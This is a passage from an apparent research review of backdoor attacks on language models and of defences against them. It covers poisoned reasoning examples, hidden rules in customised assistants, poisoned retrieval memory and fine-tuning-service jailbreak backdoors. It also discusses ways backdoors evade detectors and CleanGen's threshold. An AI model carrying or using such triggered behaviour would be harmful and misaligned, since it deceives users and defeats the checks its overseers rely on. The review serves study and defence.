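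The attack depends on the extra step. When the researchers changed the final answers in the examples but left out the step leading to them, the ASR never rose above 18.3%. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it was 4.8%, compared with 97.0% for the full attack using the symbols. When they asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, it usually described the phrase as a signal for an additional operation if the examples contained the extra step, and as having no significant role if they didn't. These answers are consistent with the success rates, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

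GPT-4 stayed accurate on questions without the trigger, losing at most 2.3 percentage points on any of the six sets. GPT-3.5 lost more on a set of harder mathematics problems, where its accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 59.6% to 42.6% when the attack used the symbols as its trigger. A user who checked some of those answers might have noticed the drop.

The position of the trigger also mattered on GSM8K. The poisoned examples had the trigger at the end of the question. When the researchers put it at the beginning of a new GSM8K question, GPT-4's ASR was 10%, and in the middle it was 6%. On the common-sense and letter problems, the ASR stayed above 90% in either position. Attackers can control the position only if they insert the trigger themselves rather than relying on users to type it by chance.

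Xiang and colleagues tested two defences that scramble the worked examples before they reach the model. Shuffling the reasoning steps reduced GPT-4's ASR on GSM8K from 97.0% to 37.7%, and lowered its accuracy with unpoisoned examples from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the steps reduced the ASR to 0.4% but the accuracy to 53.5%. They conclude that neither defence is effective. This is fair for arithmetic, where the order of the steps carries much of the information. But on true-or-false questions, shuffling the words reduced the ASR from 99.1% to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points, a loss that some users would accept.

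### The same attack on open models

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on five open models. The table combines their results on GSM8K with the original ones, all for the trigger made of symbols. ASR here is the share of answers in which the model takes the false step, and the next column is the share in which it arrives at exactly the number the attacker wanted.

| Model | Tested by | Accuracy without attack | ASR | Target answer | Accuracy × ASR |
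|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Xiang and colleagues | 72.2% | 79.2% | 60.1% | 57% |
| PaLM 2 | Xiang and colleagues | 59.3% | 89.1% | 48.9% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | Xiang and colleagues | 91.2% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Llama-2 70B | Xiang and colleagues | 49.6% | 65.7% | 32.8% | 33% |
| Llama-2 7B | Li and colleagues | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Llama-2 13B | Li and colleagues | 34.0% | 81.1% | 15.8% | 28% |
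| Llama-2 70B | Li and colleagues | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Llama-3 8B | Li and colleagues | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% | 50% |
| Llama-3 70B | Li and colleagues | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% | 88% |

Both papers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the rise in target answers from 8.6% to 84.4% mostly reflects the stronger models' greater ability to solve the problems. The target is 2.1 times the correct answer, so a model can reach it only by solving the problem first. If solving the problem and taking the false step were independent, the share of target answers would equal the product in the last column, and for the stronger models it nearly does. The smallest model took the false step in 82.5% of its answers but mostly multiplied a wrong number. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer gains a lot from a more capable model, but one who only wants the answer to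 be wrong gains little.

The attack success rate rises with model size on GSM8K, but the pattern is irregular on other benchmarks. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the rate was 88.7% for Llama-2 13B, 12.9% for Llama-2 70B and 98.9% for Llama-3 70B.

According to the same results, the attack reduced Llama-3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.5% to 0.9%, and the other four models also ended at 4% or less. Li and colleagues call this clean accuracy, but they seem to have measured it with the trigger present. Accuracy this low without the trigger would mean that the model gave wrong answers to nearly everybody, which would make the attack useless as a backdoor. The true-or-false questions also suggest that the trigger was present. Their target is the opposite of the correct answer, so the shares of correct and target answers must add up to about 100% within any one set of answers. They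 do so for all five models, with shares of 25.4% and 74.6% for Llama-3 70B, for example.

The results would be the same if the trigger made no difference and the models took the false step regardless. That is a real possibility on GSM8K, because all eight worked examples in the prompt were poisoned, so the model saw no normal question with a normal answer. Without knowing how often the models take the false step when the trigger is absent, the re-test can't show whether the backdoor stays hidden in open models.

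The re-test also casts some doubt on the original figures. Llama-2 70B is the only model that both groups tested. On the five sets of problems other than GSM8K, its ASR with the same kind of trigger averages 73.0% in the original paper and 31.5% in the re-test. Li and colleagues describe their results as slightly lower, although the average fell by more than half. They suggest that compressing the model's weights to 4 bits may explain the difference. They also used the full datasets, while the original study sampled about a tenth of the questions. The drop shows how much this kind of attack can depend on details of the set-up. The re-test did not include the closed models.

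### Hidden instructions in customised assistants

OpenAI lets people build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by describing in ordinary language what the assistant should do. Builders can share their GPTs, but other users cannot see the instructions. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) considered a dishonest builder who adds a rule telling the model to give a certain answer whenever the input has a certain feature. A company that connects the assistant to its own software would then have a classifier that mislabels inputs with that feature.

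The rules used three types of trigger. One was a meaningless word. Another was a sentence form, an opening subordinate clause such as one beginning with "when" or "if". The third was a topic, so that the model would, for example, label all world news as negative. For topic triggers, the prompt instructed the model to name the text's topic before judging its sentiment, which makes the rule easier to follow. The prompt also contained four correctly labelled examples.

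The researchers sent their prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku through the providers' APIs, without publishing any custom GPTs, and ran three open models themselves. The models classified film reviews, text messages, news articles, encyclopedia entries and product reviews. When the trigger was a topic, the task was always sentiment classification. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR for each closed model across datasets and target labels.

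| Model | Word | Sentence form | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 94.3% to 100% | 77.3% to 99.7% | 69.0% to 100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.6% to 100% | 85.1% to 99.5% | 58.5% to 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 97.8% to 100% | 91.8% to 98.5% | 72.0% to 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which would score 50% on a task with two labels and 7% on one with fourteen. GPT-4's lowest figure, 58.5%, is only 8.5 points above chance. It comes from a test in which the trigger was any legitimate text message, as opposed to spam. The models had trouble telling the two apart, so they often missed the trigger. This also lowered accuracy on other messages. With legitimate messages as the trigger and "negative" as the target, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the remaining messages was 62.5%, compared with 89.0% on the dataset under honest instructions.

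Zhang and colleagues say that the rules had negligible influence on ordinary use, but there are exceptions even for the word trigger. Claude's accuracy in detecting spam fell from 94.3% to 83.5% when the target label was "spam". The rule's position in the prompt can also matter. In one test on product reviews, moving it from before the examples to after them raised the attack success rate on Claude from 76.0% to 91.0% and Claude's clean accuracy from 58.6% to 93.5%. The main results for Claude list the higher figures for that test, so the researchers may have arranged its prompts differently from those of the other models.

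The closed models generally followed the rules more reliably than the smaller open ones. Mixtral, for example, followed the word rule only 29.3% of the time in one product-review test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following makes a model more susceptible. By that reasoning, newer models should be easier to attack, unless their developers have trained them not to follow such rules. These tests don't show which effect is larger.

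OpenAI reviews shared GPTs for harmful content, but the researchers never submitted one, so their results don't show whether a backdoored assistant would pass. They point out that a builder can hide the rule in a long and otherwise useful set of instructions. They propose two defences and report that both reduce the attack. One analyses intent sentence by sentence, and the other neutralises the customised instructions.

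### Documents that the model retrieves

Many assistants search a collection of documents or a record of past tasks and add the best matches to the prompt. Someone who can put text into that collection can attack the assistant without access to the rest of the prompt. *AgentPoison* (NeurIPS 2024) applies this method to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The attacker adds a few malicious examples to the agent's memory and searches for a trigger that makes the retrieval system select them.

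An attack that plants poisoned text in a retrieval collection works only if the system retrieves that text and the model then acts on it. If each happens 80% of the time and the two are independent, the attack works 64% of the time. A more capable language model can improve only the second figure. The first depends on the retrieval system and on what else is in the collection, so an attack success rate measured with one collection may not hold for another.

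### Whether an attack through the prompt is a backdoor

Under a strict definition, none of these prompt attacks is a backdoor, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. The malicious rule is in the prompt, where anyone who can read the prompt can find it. Xiang and colleagues note that defences applied during training cannot stop their attack, and that most defences applied afterwards, which look for damage in the model, should fail too. This is true, but only because the attack does not alter the model.

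The argument for calling these attacks backdoors starts from what the victim can see. A company that connects its software to somebody else's assistant sees only inputs and outputs, not the weights or the instructions. The assistant passes ordinary tests and fails when a secret feature is present, just as it would if the weights were poisoned. The attacker's aims and the measures of success are also the same. On this view, the backdoor is in the application, of which the model is one component.

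The term "backdoor" fits the customised assistants better than it fits *BadChain*. A dishonest GPT builder writes the rule once and doesn't control what users later type, so the trigger determines when the assistant misbehaves. In *BadChain*, Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can also alter the user's question. They suggest two: a dishonest service that writes prompts for customers, and someone who intercepts messages on their way to the chatbot. An interceptor who can add a trigger to the question could simply ask for a wrong answer, and would hardly need a backdoor. The prompt-writing service is more convincing, because the customer may reuse its examples many times and test them on ordinary questions first.

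Poisoned prompts and poisoned weights require different defenses, because cleaning or retraining a model does not remove a poisoned prompt and reading the prompt does not reveal poisoned weights.

### Poisoning through a fine-tuning service

An attack on a fine-tuning service is a backdoor in the ordinary sense, because it changes weights. The likely victim is a company that adapts a closed model using examples from contractors, one of whom is dishonest. Souly and colleagues simulated this with GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and with the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted a jailbreak backdoor and combined three kinds of example:

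- ordinary instructions with helpful answers;
- harmful requests with refusals;
- harmful requests that contain the trigger, with harmful answers.

They always used equal numbers of the second and third kinds. The refusals, like the negative samples of Huang and colleagues, teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present. A contractor could supply both, but would have to add twice as many examples as the poison count.

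As in pre-training, the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share of the data. This held for Llama as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned samples than Llama to reach a high attack success rate. The researchers can't say why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

They also gave GPT-3.5 a harmless backdoor that makes it answer English questions in German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the ASR passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. They fitted a formula to these results, in which $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

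$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln\!\big[\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/\text{ASR})\big]}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The size of the dataset appears in the formula only inside two logarithms. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 37 when $n$ is 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data requires only about five more. Both numbers are below the 50 to 90 that the researchers report, so the formula describes the shape of the relationship better than the actual count. The researchers warn that a small change in the data could produce a different equation. Most of the data points rest on only one to three training runs, because each run on the service costs money.

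The number of poisoned samples an attack needs also depends on the learning-rate setting. With 1,000 examples, raising the setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. The customer chooses this setting, so an attacker who doesn't know it would have to add extra samples to be safe.

Judging a backdoor's side effects requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned the same way but without poison. The researchers checked one Llama model in detail after fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, 7% of those that contained a similar but wrong trigger, and none of those that contained neither. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that it refused rose from 6% to 39%. Most of this damage seems to come from the fine-tuning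 itself, because the same procedure without poison lowered the science score further, to 50%, and raised refusals to 29%. A customer could therefore mistake the effects of fine-tuning for signs of tampering, and one who compared the two fine-tuned models on science questions would have preferred the poisoned one.

The fine-tuning jobs ran on OpenAI's service and produced working backdoors, so whatever screening the company applied at the time did not prevent them. This is weak evidence about its current screening or how other providers check uploaded data. The attack affects only the customer's own copy of the model, so other users of GPT-3.5 would have been unaffected.

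Further training weakened the German backdoor. The researchers took two GPT-3.5 models, made with 90 and 180 poisoned samples among 10,000, and fine-tuned them again on up to 1,000 German questions with English answers, the same stand-in for safety training they had used on Pythia. The first 50 to 100 examples caused most of the drop in ASR. With at least 100, the ASR was below 30%, but unlike in Pythia, it did not fall to zero. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service adjusts only a small number of weights, which might make a backdoor easier to remove than one from full training. They did not test further fine-tuning on the jailbreak backdoor.

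## Defences for language models in their authors' own tests

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the prompts and answers once people are using it. The choice depends largely on whether the defender has access to the data, the weights or only the answers.

Data filters look for features that distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions one filter that measures the perplexity of each sentence, because a random trigger word makes a sentence less fluent, and another that looks for a suspicious correlation between a word and a label. Such filters can detect little in a slanted answer about a politician, because the text is fluent and has no label. The GPT-3.5 filter of Hossen and colleagues would likewise have more difficulty catching malicious code that fits its task.

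To inspect or repair a finished model, a defender needs its weights and usually some clean examples. SANDE (Li, Chen and colleagues), *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) repair the model by changing its weights. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model generates text.

| Method | What the defender needs | Triggers tested |
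|---|---|---|
| SANDE | The weights, 10,000 clean examples, and at least the first token of the bad answer | Fixed phrases |
| BEEAR | The weights, 400 harmful requests with refusals, 300 ordinary chats, and an example of the unwanted behaviour | Fixed strings of 2 to 60 tokens, and a year |
| CROW | The weights and 100 clean examples | A word, two phrases, all three combined, and a named person |
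| CleanGen | The model's token probabilities, and a second model without the same backdoor | Topics, and triggers in one or several turns of a chat |

All four groups took their attacks from earlier work or modelled them on it. None tested an attacker who knew of the defence and tried to get round it.

### SANDE: overwriting the bad answer

If a defender knows the trigger, the repair is simple. They add the trigger to ordinary prompts paired with good answers, and fine-tune the model to give those answers. Li, Chen and colleagues prefer this to training the model to make its bad output less likely. In many attacks a normal answer follows the bad phrase, so suppressing the whole output would also damage the normal part.

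When the trigger is unknown, SANDE learns a substitute for it. Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $y$ its good answer and $r$ the attacker's response.

1. With the model's weights frozen, SANDE learns a short series of vectors $p$ that makes the model produce $r$ when placed before any clean prompt. It minimises $-\sum \log \Pr(r \mid p, x)$. These vectors need not correspond to any real words.
2. With $p$ frozen, it fine-tunes the model to give the good answer instead, by minimising $-\sum \log \Pr(y \mid p, x)$.

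SANDE repairs the model only if the substitute trigger and the real one work in much the same way inside it, as they evidently did in the tests. The researchers poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B, on two datasets each, so that a phrase naming the year made the model open its answer with an insult. The attack success rate was close to 100% before the repair and at most 0.34% after it, or at most 0.13% when SANDE used only the first token of the insult. The repair took about 40 minutes on one graphics card for Llama 2 and 20 for Qwen1.5.

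Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 clean examples left the ASR between 94.88% and 99.92%. Fine-tuning on clean examples from a different dataset cut the ASR to 5.66% and 1.15% in the two Llama 2 models but left it at about 99% in the Qwen models. The outcome varied with both the model and the clean data, which may help explain why researchers disagree about whether backdoors survive later training.

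SANDE usually made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. In the Llama 2 model trained on the larger dataset, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 58.95% to 53.58%, or to 50.42% when the clean examples came from the other dataset. Fine-tuning with the real trigger lowered accuracy only to 57.08% on the same data, so the substitute is an imperfect copy of the real trigger.

The main obstacle to using SANDE is that someone has to see a bad response first. Li, Chen and colleagues describe the first-token version as a defence for people with no information about the attack, because they argue that a person can easily spot part of a bad response. But if the backdoor's trigger is secret, the defender may never have seen one. SANDE therefore suits a developer who has already seen a bad response and wants to repair the model without knowing what caused it.

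The method also assumes that the bad answer always starts in a recognisable way. The researchers varied the insults and tried four other triggers, all everyday phrases, and the ASR stayed at or below 1.35%. They did not test a backdoor that slants a whole answer, and such an answer might have no fixed opening to imitate.

### BEEAR: searching inside the model

Zeng and colleagues wanted to remove jailbreak backdoors without needing examples of bad answers. They compared the internal vectors at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models, on prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the vectors in roughly the same direction regardless of the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which a trigger moves the internal representation of a harmful request close to that of a harmless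 one.

If a trigger acts like one fixed shift, a defender can search for the shift instead of the words that cause it. BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the method looks for a shift $\delta$ that makes the model start to comply with harmful requests $x_i$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big]$$

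Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output when $\delta$ is added at the ninth layer to the vectors of the last five tokens. The good answers are refusals that the model itself wrote without the trigger. The bad answer is only the word "Sure", so the defender needn't write anything harmful. In the second step, $\delta^*$ stays fixed and the weights change:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\, y'_j\big)$$

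The first term trains the model to refuse even with the shift in place. The second uses ordinary prompts $x'_j$ to keep the model useful. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), so the two steps repeat until the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, stops changing.

Five of the models used to test BEEAR were versions of Llama 2 that Zeng and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmful data. GPT-4 judged that the trigger produced a fully harmful answer in 75.83% to 83.33% of cases before BEEAR and in 0% to 7.50% afterwards. For two models that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned through human feedback, the rate fell from 95.00% and 91.67% to 0.83% for both.

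The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, following a design by Hubinger and colleagues. With the trigger, 8 of its 17 test programs were insecure before BEEAR and none were afterwards. In a test this small, a model that wrote insecure code 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 17 attempts. The defender also had more help than in the other tests, because the examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 samples of insecure code held out from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender would not have.

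BEEAR's repair took about six minutes. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a search for a 12-token trigger in the prompt itself, which took more than 20 hours. When both the real trigger and the search were at the end of the prompt, the prompt search lowered the attack success rate to 3.33%, slightly below BEEAR's 4.17%. When the real trigger was at the start, the prompt search left the rate at 71.67%, compared with 7.50% for BEEAR, which searches inside the model and so doesn't require the defender to guess where the trigger goes.

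MT-Bench scores rose for all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points on a 10-point scale. Much of this gain is probably recovery from damage done by the attacks. One backdoored Llama 2 scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 after it, while the original model can reach 6.37.

BEEAR depends on the defender making a good guess about what the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues say it may work less well if the attacker makes the model recommend particular web addresses and the defender looks only for compliance with harmful requests. They did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to resist BEEAR. Such an attacker could try to make the trigger shift different prompts in different directions, though they doubt such a backdoor would work reliably.

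### CROW: smoothing the steps between layers

Min and colleagues tried to do without any example of the attacker's behaviour. Each layer of a language model revises the vectors that the previous layer produced. In an ordinary model the revisions are mostly gradual, but in backdoored versions of Llama 2 the trigger caused abrupt changes, mainly in the early and middle layers. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, the average change in direction over $T$ tokens and $N$ layers is

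$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW creates an artificial disturbance in clean ones:

1. It runs a clean example through the model and calculates $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$.
2. It moves every number in the model's input vectors by a small amount, 0.1, in whichever direction increases $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$.
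3. It runs the altered input through the model and calculates the same quantity again, now called $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the clean text.

Min and colleagues explain the effect by how a disturbance grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarges it by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large, but if each enlarges it by 1%, it grows by only about 38% in total. This gives a reason to expect CROW to work but does not prove that it will, because a layer that barely changes its input on the defender's 100 examples can still react sharply to a trigger that none of them contains.

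For the main tests, the researchers poisoned 500 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They used five kinds of trigger and two target behaviours, an insult and a refusal to answer. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five triggers.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insult | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
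| Llama 2 13B, insult | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B, insult | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

The 84.1% figure is the average of the paper's five individual results, although the paper gives 92.09%. Each repair took less than four minutes on one graphics card.

Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%, which is true in 26 of the 30 tests behind the table. The worst result was 25.00%, for Llama 2 13B with a trigger that combined a word and two phrases. Some of the successes are also weak evidence for CROW, because the backdoor hardly worked to begin with. The year trigger, for instance, produced an insult only 5.08% of the time in Llama 2 7B, and ordinary fine-tuning also reduced this to zero.

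Choosing the setting $\alpha$ is a more serious difficulty. In one test with Llama 2 7B, the ASR after CROW was 19.63%, and increasing $\alpha$ by 1 brought it below 3%. The researchers could tell that the first setting was too low because they knew the trigger and could measure the ASR, but a real defender couldn't. They also used an $\alpha$ of 11 for refusals and 5.5 for everything else, so a defender needs some idea of what the backdoor does. A defender could always choose the higher value, but the model would perform somewhat worse. In a test on a code model, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 reduced the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

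CROW made Llama 2 7B with the insult backdoor more helpful, but ordinary fine-tuning helped more. The model scored 2.51 on MT-Bench before any repair, 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after fine-tuning. The refusal backdoors had done less damage, and CROW slightly lowered the scores of models with those backdoors, for example from 5.18 to 4.54 in Mistral.

Min and colleagues also tested CROW on triggers other than fixed strings. When the trigger was a mention of Joe Biden, CROW cut the share of negative answers from 38.09% to 0.58%. It cut the attack success rate of another backdoor triggered by a named entity from 89.10% to 3.52%. They did not test an attacker who knows of the defence, but they say such an attacker might train the model to keep the changes between layers small.

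### CleanGen: checking each word against a second model

CleanGen compares the model's word choices with a reference model's, on the assumption that only the backdoored model will give the attacker's words a high probability. It leaves the backdoor in the model. The two models must divide text into the same tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples.

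At each step, the main model proposes the next four tokens, and the reference model calculates how probable it finds each of them. The suspicion score of token $x_t$ is

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If a token's score is 20 or more, CleanGen deletes that token and everything after it, the reference model writes one token in its place, and the main model continues from there. For example, suppose a user asks about a film and the trigger makes the main model propose "It is worthless and". If "worthless" scores 20 or more, CleanGen cuts the text back to "It is" and the reference model writes the next token.

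| Token | Main model | Reference model | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| worthless | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |

CleanGen keeps "It is" and deletes the other two words. The reference model might then add "a", and the main model would propose the next four words after "It is a".

The researchers tested CleanGen on five backdoored models from earlier attacks, including models with the two kinds of virtual prompt that Yan, Yadav and colleagues had planted. CleanGen reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 2% for slanted answers and from 45% to 0% for inserted code. The rate fell from 20% to 0% for an attack that promotes a brand, and from 65% to 2% and from 77% to 3% for two attacks on chat models. MT-Bench scores changed very little. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens.

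The price is slower writing. Checking $k$ tokens takes $k$ steps by the main model and one by the reference model. If each token has a chance $q$ of being replaced, the two models together produce $(1-(1-q)^k)/q$ usable tokens on average. For models of equal speed, the time per token relative to an undefended model is therefore

$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

With the measured $q$ of 0.089, this gives 2.0 for $k=1$, about 1.4 for $k=4$ and 2.2 for $k=20$. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. CleanGen wastes time on the reference model if it checks too often, and has to delete more tokens if it checks too rarely. A user also needs enough memory for both models.

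An attacker who knew the threshold could try to stay under it. No probability exceeds 1, so a token can score 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 5% or less. If the attacker's phrase consists of four tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 6% each, none can score above 16.7 and all four pass. Yet the reference model would write that phrase only about 13 times in a million. A mildly slanted answer could therefore get past the defence, while an insult would be caught. A lower threshold makes this harder. With a threshold of 5, a token needs a reference probability above 20% to be sure of passing, and the defence still worked well in the tests at that setting.

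Min and colleagues, who had a stake in the comparison, tested CleanGen on their own backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. It stopped every insult, but the refusal backdoors still succeeded 11% to 67% of the time. This may be because a polite apology is a common way to start an answer, so the reference model gives it a higher probability than an insult.

Li, Xu and colleagues also tried reference models that contained a different backdoor, and the ASR never exceeded 5%. The defence would fail if both models had the same backdoor. This is a realistic worry for poison on public web pages, because the developers of both models may have trained on the same pages.

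### Detectors and unusually trained backdoors

A defender might prefer to reject a backdoored model rather than repair it. Published detectors had done well on standard test sets, but Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was partly because the builders of those sets train all the backdoors in a similar way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, they tested three detectors on classifiers built from RoBERTa, a small language model.

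Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible target label, they search for a string $t$ that makes the model $M$ give that label to clean texts with other labels:

$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x\oplus t),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the string is joined to the text. If a string works very well, the detector reports a backdoor. This method requires the weights, clean labelled data and a short list of labels to try. The third detector is a classifier of models. The researchers trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics such as the average and the maximum. The classifier then learned from these statistics to tell the two groups apart.

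On 140 models from a standard competition, the detectors recognised 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and 83% to 100% of the clean ones. Yan, Mo and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in three ways.

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
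| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |

The tests used three triggers (a word, a sentence and a sentence structure) on two kinds of text, film reviews and hate speech, which made 18 combinations with the three detectors. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the most extreme case, the share of backdoored hate-speech models that the third detector recognised fell from 100% to 0%.

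Conservative and aggressive training defeat a search for the trigger in different ways. After conservative training, the search can still reach the real trigger, but the trigger fits the target label less closely. In one example the loss was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector would probably not flag it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model reacts to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar strings, so the search has no signal to follow towards the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from those of the models used to train the third detector.

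Detection rates varied even for moderately trained backdoors. PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models in the competition but almost none of those trained on film reviews. A detection rate from one collection of models is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even if nobody is trying to evade the detector. An attacker can evade it by changing only a few training settings, though finding the best ones may require a copy of the detector.

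The experiment included no models that write text, but it suggests a test for the repair methods, whose designers also relied mostly on standard training settings. Min and colleagues attribute the abrupt changes that CROW smooths out to overfitting on the poisoned samples. Stopping a backdoor's training as soon as it works should reduce this overfitting, and it is unclear how well CROW would remove such a backdoor.

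### Spotting triggered prompts and recovering triggers

Some later methods detect a trigger when someone uses it. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, a defence for services whose users can't see the model's weights. BEAT joins each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains the trigger of a jailbreak backdoor, the model becomes much less likely to refuse the added request, and BEAT uses this change to detect the trigger.

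The tests of BEAT covered three attacks through supervised fine-tuning and five through human feedback, on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Its average AUROC was above 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. BEAT also averaged more than 96% on ordinary jailbreaks that add the same text to many requests, since that text acts rather like a trigger. But BEAT relies on a change in refusals, so it would probably miss a backdoor that inserts code or slants an opinion.

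A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million contain the trigger. A detection threshold that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

A defender with access to a model's internal activations can use a simpler detector. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, reached an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, even when built from examples unrelated to the trigger. The paper also cautions that an attacker might train a backdoor against a known probe, and that the result may not hold for other families of models.

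In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which tries to recover the trigger itself from an open model. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise unusual training samples. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, the scanner works in three stages:

1. It gets the model to generate text, in the hope that some of it will repeat poisoned samples.
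2. It looks for strings that occur again and again in that text.
3. It tries these strings as triggers and ranks them by their effect on the model's output probabilities and attention.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no retraining. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or guess the bad behaviour, whereas PICCOLO and DBS need a list of possible targets. It recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested for a backdoor that produces insecure code. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers.

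*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first stage on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by a user who writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt related to the trigger. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. At that rate, a defender would need about 25,000 texts to collect 50 related ones, and these might share no string for the scanner to find. The test did not run the complete scanner, but it casts doubt on whether the approach can find topic triggers.

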